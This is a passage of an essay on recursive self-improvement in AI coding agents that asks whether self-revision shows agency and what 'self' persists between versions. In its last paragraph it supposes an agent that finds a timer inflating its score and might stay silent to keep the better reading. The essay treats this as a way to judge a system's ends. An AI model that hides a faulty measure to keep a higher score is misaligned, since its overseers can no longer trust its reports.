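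A coding agent that trains a successor could change the successor's ends by choosing what to reward. Parents and teachers do something similar to children, and it isn't the same as revising one's own ends.

Keeping the same goals isn't evidence against agency either. A system whose goal is faster training has a reason to keep that goal, since a later version with a different one would be less likely to achieve faster training. The Gödel machine, for example, could replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement would better serve the old one. The new goal would then be a means to the old one, as when someone tries to become fond of running because they want to live longer.

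### What the "self" is when version one writes version two

When the smoker gives up smoking, the same woman makes the decision and lives with it, but when software revises itself, it is much less clear that the same system does both. In November 2026 the writer Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that what people call self-improvement depends on automatic signals, such as whether code passes a test, that stand in for human judgement on particular tasks. Something has to produce each signal and something has to change it, and Salvaggio doubts that a model can yet produce equally good signals for every part of its own design. Present agents are also many copies of the same trained model, and he expects their work to converge without variety from outside.

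Salvaggio's point about the "self" holds for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model, which does the thinking if anything does, stays the same throughout. When only the software around a model gets better, the blog post *recursive self improvement is three different things* calls this an improvement "of systems, not of minds". The agent that writes the new code also stays unchanged in the archive. The improvement goes into a copy, so the process is more like reproduction than changing oneself.

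His point about variety is less convincing as a general claim. All the agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine used one model, yet the final Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6% when Liu and colleagues removed the agents' ability to learn from other lineages. Copies of one model can evidently differ in useful ways if their surrounding code and history differ, although people designed the archive that preserves those differences. Salvaggio also cites a study in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. The study supports his doubts about open-ended research, at least for the models it tested, but not his doubts about tasks with a clear test.

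The best reply is that self-improvement doesn't need a self. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay from the same month by a writer who works at OpenAI, serves as this reply, though it wasn't written in answer to Salvaggio. It distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps to make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and develops its successor on its own. Iron tools helped people make more and better iron, and nobody asks what the "self" of iron is. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion, because people still seem to specify most of the tasks. Weak recursion could make AI much more capable, so Salvaggio's question doesn't show that progress will stall. But the reply depends on giving up any suggestion that this progress involves an agent revising itself.

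What carries over from one version to the next therefore matters for agency. Some writers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases in which a great deal carries over. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, distinguishes an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running, with some understanding of how that algorithm works, from an AI that does research on successors it doesn't understand. He thinks the first might be able to preserve its goals, while the second could produce successors that drift further from the original goals with each generation. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* similarly describes a "hard" kind in which the new version has exactly the same memories and goals and is only more efficient.

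This resembles the common view that you are the same person you were last year because your memories and intentions have carried over. Hyperagents have a little of this continuity. One version writes down what went wrong and what to try, and a later version acts on the notes, so a plan can outlast the version that made it. But several offspring can inherit the same notes, and they can't all be the one agent that wrote them. The notes are more like a laboratory notebook, which lets successive researchers pursue one project without making them one person.

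Live-SWE-Agent avoids this problem because it changes its own tools while working on a software fault. The same running copy continues after the change, with the same task and the same record of what it has done. If it then uses the new tool to finish the task, the system that made the change also benefits from it. However, it has revised only its means of doing the task, and its goal stays the same.

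### What to look for in a given system

Self-revision isn't necessary for agency. The sponge larva can't redesign itself, and people pursued goals long before anyone could alter a brain on purpose. It isn't sufficient either, since the compiler and the programs in Tierra have no goals. Whether it is evidence of agency depends on why the revision happened.

Self-improvement is often useful only for what it makes possible later, so a system that improves itself at the right times shows sensitivity to later effects. Suppose a coding agent has to fix several faults that take it 10 minutes each. It could first spend an hour building a better editing tool, which would cut the time to 7 minutes per fault. With 50 faults, building the tool reduces the total from 500 minutes to 60 + 50 × 7 = 410, but with 10 faults it raises the total from 100 minutes to 130. The totals are equal at 20 faults. If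 the agent builds the tool for 50 faults but not for 10, without anyone having suggested the tool, that is good evidence of planning. If it builds the tool in both cases, it may just have a habit of building tools.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides little evidence of this kind, because its loop requires a revision in every round. An agent that improves its code because it was instructed to is doing an assigned task, and the fact that the code is its own is no further evidence of agency. Someone judging a system should therefore check first whether its instructions required the revision, and then whether the system tests the revision and undoes it if the test fails. In the compiler's case, people order the revision and check it.

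Evidence about a system's ends is harder to get, but its response to a faulty evaluator can provide some. Suppose the coding agent finds that the timer leaves out the time spent loading data, and that its 12% improvement is really 3% when this is included. An agent pursuing only a better timer reading would have no reason to mention the fault. If the agent corrects the timer even though this lowers its score, and would do so even when nobody was likely to check, its end was probably faster training. It has still only corrected a measure of that end. To revise the end itself, it would have to find a reason to think faster training wasn't worth pursuing, and then act differently because of it, including on tasks where its instructions and score still favoured speed.
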